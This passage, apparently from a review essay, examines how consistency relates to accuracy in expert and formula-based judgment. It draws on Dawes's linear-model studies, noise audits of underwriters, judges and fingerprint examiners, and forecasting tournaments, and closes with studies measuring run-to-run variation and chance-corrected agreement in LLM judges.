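When C is zero, perfect consistency multiplies accuracy by 1/R_s. For a judge with an R_s of 0.8, accuracy rises by a quarter, which is useful if it goes from 0.6 to 0.75 but negligible if it goes from 0.04 to 0.05. If G is negative, because the judge weights the cues in the wrong direction, consistency makes the judgments worse.

R_s differs slightly from agreement between repeated judgments. A grader who adds up marks for five features but always fails an essay with invented references could repeat every verdict exactly and still have an R_s below 1, because the rule isn't linear. With people the difference is often small. Goldberg cites a decade of research in which linear formulas predicted clinicians' judgments about as well as the clinicians' own repeated judgments did. The difference may not be small for a model judge. If greedy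 decoding and batch-invariant kernels have already removed its run-to-run noise, a formula fitted to its verdicts can help only by discarding non-linear patterns, some of which may be worth keeping.

### Random and equal weights

A formula fitted to an expert's judgments could succeed because it preserves the expert's wisdom, or merely because it is a formula. Dawes reported a test of this in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For each of five data sets, he and a colleague generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether each cue should count for or against. They first put the cues on a common scale, since adding a raw test score of 700 to a grade average of 3.5 would be meaningless. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

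| Task | Judges | Formula fitted to judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
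| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not given |

Formulas fitted to the judges did better than random weights on two tasks and worse on three. Apart from knowing which way each cue pointed, then, the judges' weights added little or nothing. Equal weights beat the formulas fitted to the judges on all five tasks. They also beat the weights fitted to outcomes on three of the four tasks with a figure for new cases, because fitted weights are unstable in small samples. Dawes puts the requirement at 15 or 20 cases per cue before fitted weights do better than equal ones. (The faculty-ratings row is weaker than it looks. The judges there were an admissions committee, and only 23 of the 111 students had comparable committee ratings.)

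Weights matter so little because sums of the same cues tend to resemble each other. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, X + 2Y still has a correlation of 0.80 with 2X + Y. Adding cues also does something that no single cue can. If m standardised cues have an average correlation of r with the outcome and of q with one another, their plain sum has a correlation with the outcome of

m × r / √(m + m(m − 1)q)

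Four cues with r = 0.3 and q = 0.2 give 0.47. The benefit shrinks as the cues overlap more, and at q = 0.8 four cues with the same r give 0.33.

Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, extended the test to hiring. Psychologists with doctorates had assessed 847 candidates for management jobs at two companies, using interviews, group discussions and tests. They rated each candidate on seven dimensions, such as leadership and communication, and then gave an overall rating. Supervisors later rated the candidates' performance at work. Yu and Kuncel combined the seven ratings with random positive weights in two ways, either drawing one set of weights for all candidates or drawing a new set for each candidate. They repeated each procedure 10,000 times. These are the correlations with later job performance:

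| Sample | Expert's overall rating | Random weights, new for each candidate | Random weights, same for all | Plain sum | Best-fitting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Company B, first sample | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Company B, second sample | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.30 |

Using the same random weights for every candidate roughly doubled the correlation, even though the weights contained no more information about what makes a good manager. A fixed set of random weights beat the experts in 77% of runs at Company A and in every run at Company B, where the experts' overall ratings did hardly better than random weights that changed with each candidate. The last column overstates how well the best-fitting weights predict, because they were fitted and tested on the same candidates.

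This is strong evidence that a fixed formula improves consistency, but not that it reduces run-to-run noise specifically. Each sample pools the verdicts of 23 to 30 assessors, so some of the inconsistency was between people, who may have weighted the dimensions differently. A single model judge doesn't have that source of inconsistency, so a fixed formula has less to remove.

### How much consistency is worth across studies

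*Determinants of linear judgment*, a working paper by Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), gathered lens model statistics from 78 papers covering 259 tasks. (The published version, from 2008, covers 249 tasks from 86 papers.) In the working paper, mean achievement was 0.55, matching 0.81, consistency 0.80 and predictability 0.79. Formulas fitted to the judges would have had a mean achievement of 0.64.

Consistency alone therefore raises the average correlation from 0.55 to 0.64. The best linear formulas averaged 0.79, so consistency closes a little over a third of the gap. The estimate probably favours formulas, because most of the tasks were laboratory tasks, often designed so that a linear rule was correct, and Karelaia and Hogarth set C to zero when a paper with such a task did not report C.

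In some of their comparisons, greater consistency did not come with greater accuracy. After allowing for differences between the tasks, experts applied their policies more consistently than novices, but the weights they gave the cues matched reality no better and they were no more accurate overall. Among tasks with more than three cues, judges who were given the cue values were more consistent than judges who had to work them out (0.83 against 0.75) but less accurate (0.46 against 0.62). The tasks and participants differed, so giving judges the values may not have caused the lower accuracy.

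Feedback helped most when it told people how the cues related to the outcome. Telling them whether they had been right, or how they had weighted the cues themselves, had no clear benefit. In a rubric, the helpful part would be stating how much each criterion should count, which is information about the task and not just a procedure.

*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compares judges with formulas fitted to their judgments on 39 tasks in medicine, business, education and psychology. Studies in which judges received feedback or could learn were excluded, on the grounds that professionals rarely get such help. The formula had the higher correlation in 28 tasks and the judge in ten, with one tie. The median gain from using the formula was 0.04. The clearest exception was clinicians estimating IQ from inkblot tests, who beat their own formulas by 0.14 and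 0.17. So consistency doesn't always improve judgment, and when it does, the improvement is usually modest.

### Objections

A formula might predict from someone's habits that they will go to the cinema this evening, but a friend who knows that they broke a leg this morning will predict better. Meehl gave this kind of example, and such facts are now called "broken-leg" cues. Yu and Kuncel reply that these cues are rare by definition and that experts see them too often because they are drawn to vivid stories. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of 1,000 cases, and ten of its errors involve a broken leg. An expert who overrules it in those ten cases and in 40 ordinary ones corrects 18 answers (the ten, plus eight of the 40 where the formula was wrong) and spoils 32. An expert who overrules it in the same ten cases but only ten ordinary ones corrects 12 and spoils eight.

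The reply works for average accuracy. It is less convincing if missing a broken leg does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, because then even the expert with 40 false alarms does more good than harm. One compromise is to make the decisive fact an automatic fail in the formula, but that works only for facts somebody foresaw. People may also simply dislike visible mistakes. Dawes recalls a hospital that dropped a formula for reading MMPI profiles because it made "obvious errors", although no clinician was known to do better.

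Critics also say that the outcomes in these studies, such as first-year grades or a supervisor's rating, are poor stand-ins for what matters. Dawes answers that distant outcomes are harder for everyone to predict, and that critics had had 25 years to find one that favoured experts. His reply mostly shifts the burden of proof. Kaufmann and Wittmann provide better evidence. They found formulas more successful when the outcome was objective than when it was a test score or somebody's opinion, possibly because experts share some of the prejudices of the people who supply the opinions. If so, using opinions as the outcome would tend to understate the value of a formula.

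Most of these results are also correlations, which ignore whether scores are too high or too low overall. Dawes defends the use of correlation by pointing out that most social choices are comparative, as when a department has ten places and wants the ten best applicants. This defence doesn't cover a judge that must decide whether a single answer is correct. A formula for that task needs a cut-off as well as weights, and a badly placed cut-off can produce wrong verdicts even when the ranking is good.

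One study that Dawes discusses addresses the worry that researchers picked weak experts or tasks that suited formulas. In it, 43 bank loan officers had to say which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios they had asked for. The officers were right 74% of the time, and formulas fitted to their judgments were right 72% of the time. This was the only published exception Dawes knew of to the finding that such formulas beat the experts they are modeled on, which is called bootstrapping. A reanalysis that corrected for the skewed distribution of the ratios reversed the result, and 72% of the formulas beat their officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities gave the right answer 80% of the time. These skilled officers had chosen the right information but lost some of its value by combining it in their heads.

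Dawes claims that formulas beat experts when both use the same inputs and those inputs can be coded as numbers. An expert who can ask another question, or notice something that has no column in the data, may have an advantage that these comparisons exclude. The assessors in the hiring study may have had such extra information, including interviews and résumés, and still did worse than a plain sum. That result supports formulas for one kind of task, but it doesn't show that they would win in general.

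### Collecting and combining

A procedure can standardize how a judge collects information, how the judge combines it, or both. Most of the research on formulas concerns combination, though people often cite it in support of checklists. Researchers usually gave the expert and the formula the same facts, so how those facts were collected could not explain the difference in their results. A checklist followed by a free verdict standardizes only the collection and leaves the judge to combine the information. Dawes thought people were bad at combining information, though good at choosing and coding it.

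In a study of Hodgkin's disease that Dawes describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients, then rated the overall severity of the disease. These ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but the features the doctors had coded did predict survival when a regression combined them. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that formulas fitted to the doctors' overall ratings did no better than the doctors themselves (a difference of −0.01). Making these doctors consistent would not have improved their predictions, because their way of combining the features was uninformative and needed different weights.

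Structured professional judgment, a common approach to assessing the risk that a patient or prisoner will be violent, lies between a checklist and a formula. With the HCR-20, a widely used instrument, the assessor follows a manual to rate 20 risk factors as absent, partly present or present. The assessor then judges the overall risk to be low, moderate or high, without using fixed cutoff scores. An actuarial instrument would instead add up the items and read the risk from a table. The final judgment lets the assessor consider a broken-leg fact (a rare but decisive one), such as a recent threat against a named person, and what would reduce the risk, but it also allows inconsistency that a formula would remove.

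Older studies of violence prediction give some idea of how much that inconsistency reduces accuracy. Kaufmann and Wittmann list three in which professionals saw 17 or 19 items of information about each patient or prisoner and forecast violence without a formula. Replacing the professionals with formulas that modeled their own judgments would have changed the correlation by 0.00, 0.03 and 0.06. These figures are rough, because two of the studies used only 40 patients each and the other used 33 prisoners. They suggest that combining the information inconsistently was a minor problem in these groups, but they don't show whether the professionals weighted the information well.

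The hiring study tests a free last step more directly, because each assessor rated seven dimensions before giving an overall verdict. Adding up the assessor's own ratings predicted performance better than the verdict did in all three samples, by 0.02, 0.17 and 0.09. The size of the loss may differ for violence assessors, who have different training and predict a much rarer outcome. Yu and Kuncel also suggest keeping the expert involved, either by letting the expert choose the weights that software then applies, or by adding the overall verdict to the formula as another input so that any insight it contains is still used.

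### Combining a model's ratings by formula

The same comparison is easy to set up for a model judge. The model rates each answer on several criteria and then gives a holistic verdict. Researchers compute a plain sum of the ratings and check both the sum and the verdict against trusted labels. Because the ratings are the same in both conditions, any difference in accuracy comes from how they are combined. A third condition without criteria would show how collecting the ratings affects accuracy. In the RAND comparison of grading methods, splitting a grade into criteria lowered accuracy, which suggests that collecting separate ratings can do harm. But comparing whole methods changes both how ratings are collected and how they are combined, so it can't show whether a formula would produce a more accurate result from the same ratings.

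The gain may be smaller here than in the hiring study. First, a formula removes inconsistency only from how the ratings are combined. If the model rates "use of evidence" 3 on one run and 5 on the next, the sum changes too, whereas the MMPI scores in Goldberg's study stayed the same however tired the psychologist was. Second, a model that has just written down five ratings may give a verdict very close to their average, leaving the formula almost nothing to correct. Third, a strong halo effect would make the ratings overlap, so adding them would gain little, as the drop from 0.47 to 0.33 in the four-cue example shows.

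By the rule of 15 or 20 cases per cue, a rubric with seven criteria needs 105 to 140 answers with trusted labels before fitted weights are likely to beat equal ones. Equal weights need no labels, but the ratings still have to be on a comparable scale. If a model gives nearly every answer a 4 for clarity and spreads its ratings for evidence from 1 to 5, differences in the plain sum mostly reflect evidence, even if the rubric weights the two equally.

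## How much do professionals disagree, and what do structured procedures change?

A noise audit measures disagreement among professionals directly, whereas fitting a formula to an expert's judgments gives only indirect evidence of inconsistency. An organisation gives the same realistic cases to many of its professionals, who each work alone and answer with a number, and the auditors measure how much the answers vary. In Nesterak's interview, Kahneman recommends an audit to any organisation whose employees do interchangeable work, such as emergency doctors, federal judges or insurance underwriters. *Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016) begins with a customer who accidentally ran such a test by sending one application to two offices of a financial services firm. The offices returned very different quotes, although both were supposed to follow the same guidelines.

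The auditors don't need to know the correct answer. If two people give answers y₁ and y₂ to a case whose correct answer is t, then

y₁ − y₂ = (y₁ − t) − (y₂ − t)

When professionals judge the same case, the correct answer is the same for all of them, so the spread of their answers is also the spread of their errors. If one underwriter quotes $9,500 and another quotes $16,700, their errors add up to at least $7,200, whatever the right premium is. An audit therefore estimates the noise term in the equation for mean squared error. The total error can't be smaller than this term, but the audit gives no information about bias.

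### The insurance audit

In remarks reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019), Kahneman traced his interest in noise to an audit at an insurance company. The cases were routine for specialists who insure financial firms against fraud. About 50 underwriters (48 according to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem With 'Noise'*) read a case and put a dollar value on it. The measure of noise was the difference between the premiums of two randomly chosen underwriters, divided by the average of those premiums.

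The company's executives expected a difference of about 10%. The median difference was 55% for underwriters, and Becker's Hospital Review's *The ironically quiet threat plaguing organizations* reports 43% for claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out. The quotes of $9,500 and $16,700 are 55% apart by this measure (7,200/13,100), so they are a typical pair. When Kahneman and his co-authors on the 2021 book *Noise*, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, asked 828 senior executives in various industries how much expert judgments would vary, the median answer was also 10%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*.

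A senior executive estimated that the noise cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The figure did not come from the audit, which cannot identify which quotes were wrong. But the errors would not cancel out, because overpricing loses customers and underpricing brings in customers who cost more than they pay.

The 55% figure doesn't distinguish between level, pattern and occasion noise, which need different remedies. Telling a severe underwriter to charge less would reduce only level noise. To separate the three kinds, auditors need each person to judge several cases, some of them twice.

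### Judges: level noise and pattern noise

With several cases, an auditor can split each judgment into parts:

judgment = average for the case + judge's overall severity + judge's particular reaction to the case + variation on the occasion

The last three terms produce level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. If they are independent, their variances add up:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

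*Sentence Decisionmaking* (Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues, 1981) reports such an audit of US federal judges. Interviewers visited 264 judges in late 1979 and asked each to sentence the same 16 hypothetical offenders. Each case was a bank robbery or a fraud, described by seven facts, including the offender's age, record and role in the crime. The judges could impose any mixture of prison, supervision and fines, but had to state the time the offender should actually serve, which avoided a common confusion about parole. The table shows how much each source contributed to the variance in 208 judges' sentences.

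| Source of variance | Prison time | Supervised time | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The case | 45% | 1% | 4% |
| Judge's overall severity (level noise) | 21% | 55% | 38% |
| Judge's reaction to particular features (pattern noise) | 23% | 25% | 46% |
| Everything else | 11% | 19% | 12% |

For prison time, level and pattern noise together account for about as much variance as differences between cases do. The average sentence was seven years, and the paper's sums of squares imply a standard deviation of roughly two and a half to three years for each kind of noise. Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the 2021 book, puts the difference between two randomly chosen judges at 3.5 years. Half of the pattern noise came from the type of offence, because judges disagreed about how serious robbery is compared with fraud. Two judges could therefore be equally severe on average and still give the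 same robber very different sentences.

Each judge saw each case only once, so the audit could not isolate occasion noise, and the last row may include some of it. Each case was also described by only seven facts on a card, less than a judge would learn in court. Clancy and colleagues warn readers to treat the percentages as indications of disagreement, not as precise measures of disparity in real sentences.

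### Fingerprint examiners: occasion noise

Occasion noise is hard to measure in people because they remember their earlier answers. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) avoided this in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* by waiting about seven months before retesting. They gave each of 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that the examiner had already compared, without saying so. Examiners could declare a match, rule one out, or call the pair inconclusive. The researchers knew which pairs came from the same finger, so they could also check accuracy. The table compares how often examiners repeated their own decisions with how often a second examiner reached the same decision.

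| First decision | Same examiner repeats it | Another examiner agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Match, rated easy or moderate | 92% | 85% |
| Match, rated difficult | 69% | 55% |
| Exclusion, rated easy or moderate | 88% | 77% |
| Exclusion, rated difficult | 70% | 50% |
| Wrong exclusion | 30% | 19% |

Examiners disagreed with their own earlier decisions more than half as often as they disagreed with each other, so much of the disagreement between examiners is not a lasting difference of opinion. Most changes were to or from "inconclusive", and the changes were concentrated on particular borderline pairs. The length of the interval made little difference. When judging whether a print was good enough to identify someone, examiners repeated 92.2% of their decisions within days and 89.7% after seven months.

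The last row is the most useful for judging how well consistency indicates accuracy. Examiners repeated about 90% of their correct matches but only 30% of their wrong exclusions, so a changed answer was a sign of possible error. But only 21% of the wrong exclusions became correct matches on the second attempt, and many more became inconclusive. Ulery and colleagues estimate that examiners wrongly excluded 8.8% of the matching pairs. That rate would fall to 2.7% if the same examiner had to confirm each exclusion months later, and to 1.7% if a second examiner did. A second examiner does better because some examiners make this error far more often than others and tend to repeat it.

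### What sentencing guidelines changed

Audits helped to change how American courts sentence people. Anderson, Kling and Stith (1999), in *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, describe one from 1974 in which 50 federal judges sentenced offenders from identical reports. In one case the sentences ran from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Congress passed a reform in 1984, and federal sentencing guidelines took effect in November 1987. The judge worked out a score for the offence and another for the offender's criminal record, then looked up the permitted range in a grid of 258 boxes. The top of each range was about 25% above the bottom. A judge could depart from the range if the case was unusual, or if the prosecutor agreed that the offender had helped to convict others. The guidelines were thus a mechanical combination with a small holistic judgment at the end. (Since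 2005 they have been only advisory.)

Anderson and colleagues measured the effect by comparing judges in courts that assign cases at random. Over enough cases, two judges in the same office should receive similar offenders, so a lasting difference in their average sentences must come from the judges. The data covered 77,201 cases in 26 offices, and a statistical model corrected for differences that arise by chance. Two typical judges in the same office differed by about 17% of the average sentence in 1986–87 and about 11% in 1988–93.

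The gap narrowed by a third in percentage terms, but only from 4.9 months to 3.9, because sentences became longer. It is also unclear how much of the change the guidelines caused, because Congress had introduced mandatory minimum sentences for drug offences in 1986 and about half of the cases filed in 1988–89 fell outside the guidelines. In the most conservative comparison, which follows the same judges and leaves out 1988, the fall is about as large as the margin of error.

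This method detects only level noise. Pattern noise, which was at least as large in the 1979 audit, may have fallen by more or less than these figures suggest.

Some discretion moved from judges to prosecutors and investigators. Once judges had to follow the grid, sentences depended more on what prosecutors charged and how investigators measured the quantity of drugs. In 1994, judges gave defendants reductions for helping prosecutors in 8.5% of cases in Connecticut and 49.3% in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. Anderson and colleagues did not measure the total variation across these decisions, so the fall in noise among judges may overstate the fall that defendants experienced. Parole boards also had their own grid before the reform, which may have already evened out the time people served.

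It is harder to tell whether sentences became more accurate, because there is no known correct sentence to compare them with. The US Sentencing Commission reported in 1991 that unwarranted disparity had fallen, but it had sorted cases by the factors in its own guidelines. Anderson and colleagues object that this showed only that judges were following the guidelines more closely. Critics also complained that the guidelines made sentences too severe and treated different offenders too much alike. If they were right, the reform increased bias while reducing noise.

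### Structured interviews

Hiring judgments are easier to evaluate because employers can later see how well the people they hire work. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses questions along the way and forms an overall impression. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same job-related questions, and the interviewer scores each answer against written descriptions of good and poor ones. Researchers measure reliability by how closely two interviewers' ratings of the same candidates agree, and validity by how strongly the ratings correlate with later job performance. Structured interviews have generally done better on both measures, which makes them a good counterexample to the idea that procedures only make judgments more alike.

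The gain in accuracy may not come from consistency, and the attenuation formula gives a way to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unstructured interviews have a validity of 0.20 and structure raises reliability from 0.5 to 0.8. If the interviewers were still measuring the same thing with less noise, validity would rise by a factor of √(0.8/0.5), to 0.25. If it rose to 0.35 instead, the rest of the gain would have to come from measuring something more relevant. Structured interviews change the questions as well as the scoring, and better questions could easily produce that extra gain, since asking a programmer to find a bug brings out information that a conversation about hobbies doesn't.

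Reliability figures also depend on study design. Two interviewers on one panel hear the same answers, so differences in the questions asked can't lower their agreement, as they can when each interviews the candidate separately. A comparison that used panels for one kind of interview and separate meetings for the other could therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the improvement.

### The mediating assessments protocol

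Kahneman, Sibony and the strategy researcher Dan Lovallo adapted the structured interview to large, one-off decisions, such as whether to buy a company. Their mediating assessments protocol has four main steps:

1. Before studying the proposal, the decision makers list the handful of separate assessments that the decision depends on, such as the strength of the target's management.
2. Different people make each assessment from the evidence, as independently as possible, and compare the case with similar ones where they can.
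3. The decision makers discuss one assessment at a time. Each person writes down a rating before the discussion and another after it.
4. Only then do they form an overall view. They keep all the ratings in front of them but don't use a formula.

The protocol standardises how information is collected and delays the holistic judgment without removing it. Some of its parts are better supported than others. Research on structured interviews supports scoring separate qualities on defined scales, and the value of independent ratings follows mathematically, because averaging them cancels some of their errors.

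The evidence is mixed on whether an overall judgment made after separate ratings predicts performance as well as the sum of those ratings. In Yu and Kuncel's hiring study, a plain sum of the assessors' own ratings predicted performance better than their overall judgments. In the Israeli army in the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers score recruits on six traits, then close their eyes and give an overall score. He recalled that this score predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six. Both procedures had separate ratings before the overall judgment, so the results may differ because of the people, the traits or the outcome.

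Nobody seems to have published a controlled trial of the whole protocol. Its accuracy would be difficult to test because a company rarely makes enough comparable acquisitions to learn from the results. Researchers could test its consistency more easily by giving one file to 20 groups of managers, having half of them use the protocol, and comparing the spread of decisions between the two halves.

### Bias, information and noise in forecasts

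Forecasting tournaments provide many judgments and known outcomes. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, used one to study why some ways of organising forecasters improve their accuracy. Their model includes information as well as bias and noise, because a good forecaster's answers should vary from one question to the next.

They illustrate it with a forecaster who must give the probability that two coin tosses both land heads. Without clues, the correct answer is 0.25. Someone who sees the first toss should answer 0.5 after a head and 0 after a tail. This variation is information because it is related to the outcome. Someone who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time would answer 0.36 without clues, which is bias. Someone who mistakes an unrelated toss for the first one would also switch between 0.5 and 0, but this variation is noise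 because it is unrelated to the outcome.

For real events, the model assumes a hidden score Z* for each event, which happens if Z* is above zero. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another score, Z. The three components are:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z*
- information = covariance of Z and Z*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in a tournament run by a US intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. The questions were about political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by a certain date. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a short course in probability, and some to teams that discussed their forecasts online. Satopää and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between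 the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The table shows how much of the comparison group's Brier score each component removed, for forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known.

| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, for individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Training, for teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% |
| Teaming, for untrained people | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
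| Teaming, for trained people | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |

Training worked almost entirely by reducing noise, although its designers had meant it to reduce biases. Teaming also reduced bias and added information, which makes sense because teammates can correct each other and share what they know. By this account, a procedure can make judgments more accurate mainly by making them less noisy. A follow-up, *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), found that simple averaging of forecasts works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduce bias and add information.

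The result depends on the model's definitions. "Bias" here means only a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate the probability of change. Overconfidence is classed as noise, because forecasts that are too close to 0 or 1 vary too much. The training course included warnings about overconfidence, so some of the noise reduction in the table would be called bias reduction in most psychology textbooks. The noise term also includes stable differences between forecasters, and it may include errors in the model, though Satopää and colleagues tested the model on simulated data to make this less likely. The table therefore doesn't show that trained forecasters would have given more similar answers if asked the same question twice.

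### Is the variation unwanted?

An audit without correct answers treats all disagreement as error, but some disagreement may be reasonable. In a review of the 2021 book, Prospect's *Signal failure* asks why variation in judgment should count as noise at all, and what the signal is supposed to be. TRAC's *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* makes a similar point about courts, where differences between judges are not necessarily unwarranted disparity. In terms of the earlier algebra, the correct answer cancels only if both people are aiming at the same one. If their targets are t₁ and t₂, then

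y₁ − y₂ = (y₁ − t₁) − (y₂ − t₂) + (t₁ − t₂)

An audit measures the left-hand side, and it can't separate the errors from the difference in targets.

Sibony said in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly that noise means only unwanted variability, and that variability is sometimes harmless or even desirable. His example of unwanted variability is a patient who gets different diagnoses from two doctors, at least one of whom must be wrong. The distinction is convincing for diagnoses and fingerprints, which have a right answer, and fairly convincing for insurance, since a company presumably wants one price for one risk. But someone still has to decide which variation is unwanted, because the audit can't show that.

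Fairness is a better reply for sentencing. Marvin Frankel, a federal judge who campaigned for the reform, observed that some judges gave draft evaders the maximum sentence while others gave them almost no time in prison. Anderson and colleagues quote Frankel saying it was "not directly pertinent" which group was right. A defendant who is assigned a judge at random has a complaint either way. The argument justifies making sentences more alike, but it doesn't favour any particular sentence.

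Auditors can learn more by asking people what they were trying to achieve. Clancy and colleagues did this for four of each judge's 16 cases. A majority of judges named the same main goal in only three of the 16 cases. In half of the cases, judges who wanted to keep the offender off the streets gave significantly longer prison terms, while those who aimed at rehabilitation gave shorter ones. The judges named their goals after choosing the sentences, so some may have picked a goal to justify the sentence. Even so, comparing only judges who share a goal would better estimate how much people disagree when they are trying to do the same thing.

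## How much do model judgments vary, and does stability show that they are right?

Unlike the fingerprint examiners, a model keeps no memory between separate calls, so researchers can give it the same case many times. Several teams have done this, and their results range from almost no variation to nearly as much as a coin toss.

### Repeated runs of one judge

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open-weight judges three times each on the same prompts. In one task, the judge decided whether a summary was factually consistent with its article. In another, it compared two chatbots' replies from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, and could declare a tie. The table shows how consistent each judge's answers were across runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and how often they matched human labels.

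| Judge | Summaries: alpha | Summaries: balanced accuracy | Chatbots: alpha | Chatbots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 59.1% | 0.27 | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 0.51 | 66.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 79.4% | 0.56 | 71.9% |

The reference was one human label for each summary and the majority human vote for each pair of chatbots. Balanced accuracy averages the success rates on consistent and inconsistent summaries, so a judge can't do well just by always giving the more common label. No judge reached an alpha of 0.8, the usual standard for good agreement. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict on a pair of chatbots in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

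In both tasks the more consistent judges were also more accurate. This is weak evidence that consistency improves accuracy, because there were only three judges and a more capable model is probably better at both. Changing the consistency of a single judge is more informative. When Haldar and Hockenmaier switched sampling off on the summaries, so that each judge should always return the same verdict, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points. None of these drops was larger than the standard deviation between ordinary runs, so the safer conclusion is that removing the noise left accuracy about the same, although they describe the result as a trade-off between reliability and performance. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is expected if the judges' usual verdicts were mostly right.

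*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) used many more repeats on far fewer cases. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared the same two answers to each of 29 questions 50 times at temperature 1. The flip rate for a question is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for one judge and 13.9% for the other, but the medians were only 4% and 6%. Verdicts on most questions were fairly stable, but each judge had eight questions with flip rates above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, and a rate above 50% is possible only because the judge could also declare a tie.

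A flip rate understates how often a rerun changes the verdict. If 10% of verdicts on a question depart from the usual one, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). But Yagubyan chose answers that were close in quality. The judges scored them 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average, so verdicts on more uneven pairs would probably flip less often. Yagubyan also randomised which answer came first, which may have caused some of the flips.

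At temperature zero, the average flip rates fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) tested four newer judges at that setting, rerunning each ten times through Google's cloud service. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro flipped 4.9%. The highest rate for any judge on any benchmark was 9.7%. So even with sampling off, no single figure describes the run-to-run noise of model judges.

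Neither study measured whether the verdicts were right. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 runs matched the majority verdict from all 50 with 95% probability on average. Yagubyan calls verdicts outside the majority "incorrect outcomes", but they are incorrect only in the sense that they differ from the judge's own usual verdict. If a judge picked the worse answer in 49 of 50 runs, this method would count only the run where it picked the better answer as an error.

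### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, corrects for chance agreement. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement we would expect if each set of judgments kept its overall frequency of each verdict but the verdicts fell on cases at random. Yagubyan's two judges had the same majority verdict on 22 of the 29 questions, or 76%. Chance alone would produce about 51% agreement, so kappa is 0.51, which means the judges achieved about half of the possible improvement over chance. Krippendorff's alpha can also handle more than two sets of ratings and count a one-point difference as less serious than a three-point one.

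Correcting for chance agreement matters most when a judge gives nearly everything the same score. In an invented example, a judge rates 1,000 passages for originality twice and gives almost all of them zero. Each run gives 20 passages a score above zero, but only five passages are the same in both runs. The two runs agree on whether the score is zero for 970 passages, or 97%. Chance agreement is already 96.08% (0.98² + 0.02²), so kappa is only 0.23. The judge appears consistent because it gives almost every passage zero, but it is poor at identifying the same passages as original twice.

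Another coefficient, Gwet's AC1, gives a very different result. For two possible verdicts, it sets p_e to 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of one verdict. Here π is 0.02, so p_e is 0.039 and AC1 is 0.97. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, prefers AC1 because kappa can look paradoxically low, or become undefined, when a judge is almost unanimous. That preference is reasonable for an auditor who wants to know whether a document will pass if it is judged again, but kappa is more informative for someone using the judge to find rare exceptions.

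Shergadwala also compared the reasons judges gave. Four judges repeatedly checked whether texts from two human-resources applications followed their instructions, and their yes-or-no verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. But in the worst case, on an instruction that required counting, the most common figure in the justifications appeared in only about 19% of runs. A text has one word count, so roughly four-fifths of those justifications must have contained a wrong number. The verdict could still be right, for instance if the text was well under the limit, but its stability is no evidence that the judge counted the words correctly.

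*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 judges from nine providers in about 541,000 judgments, all at temperature zero. On MT-Bench the judges matched human preferences 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie, whereas kappa seems to include them. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, but with three equally common verdicts, correcting 85% agreement for chance would give a kappa of about 0.78.

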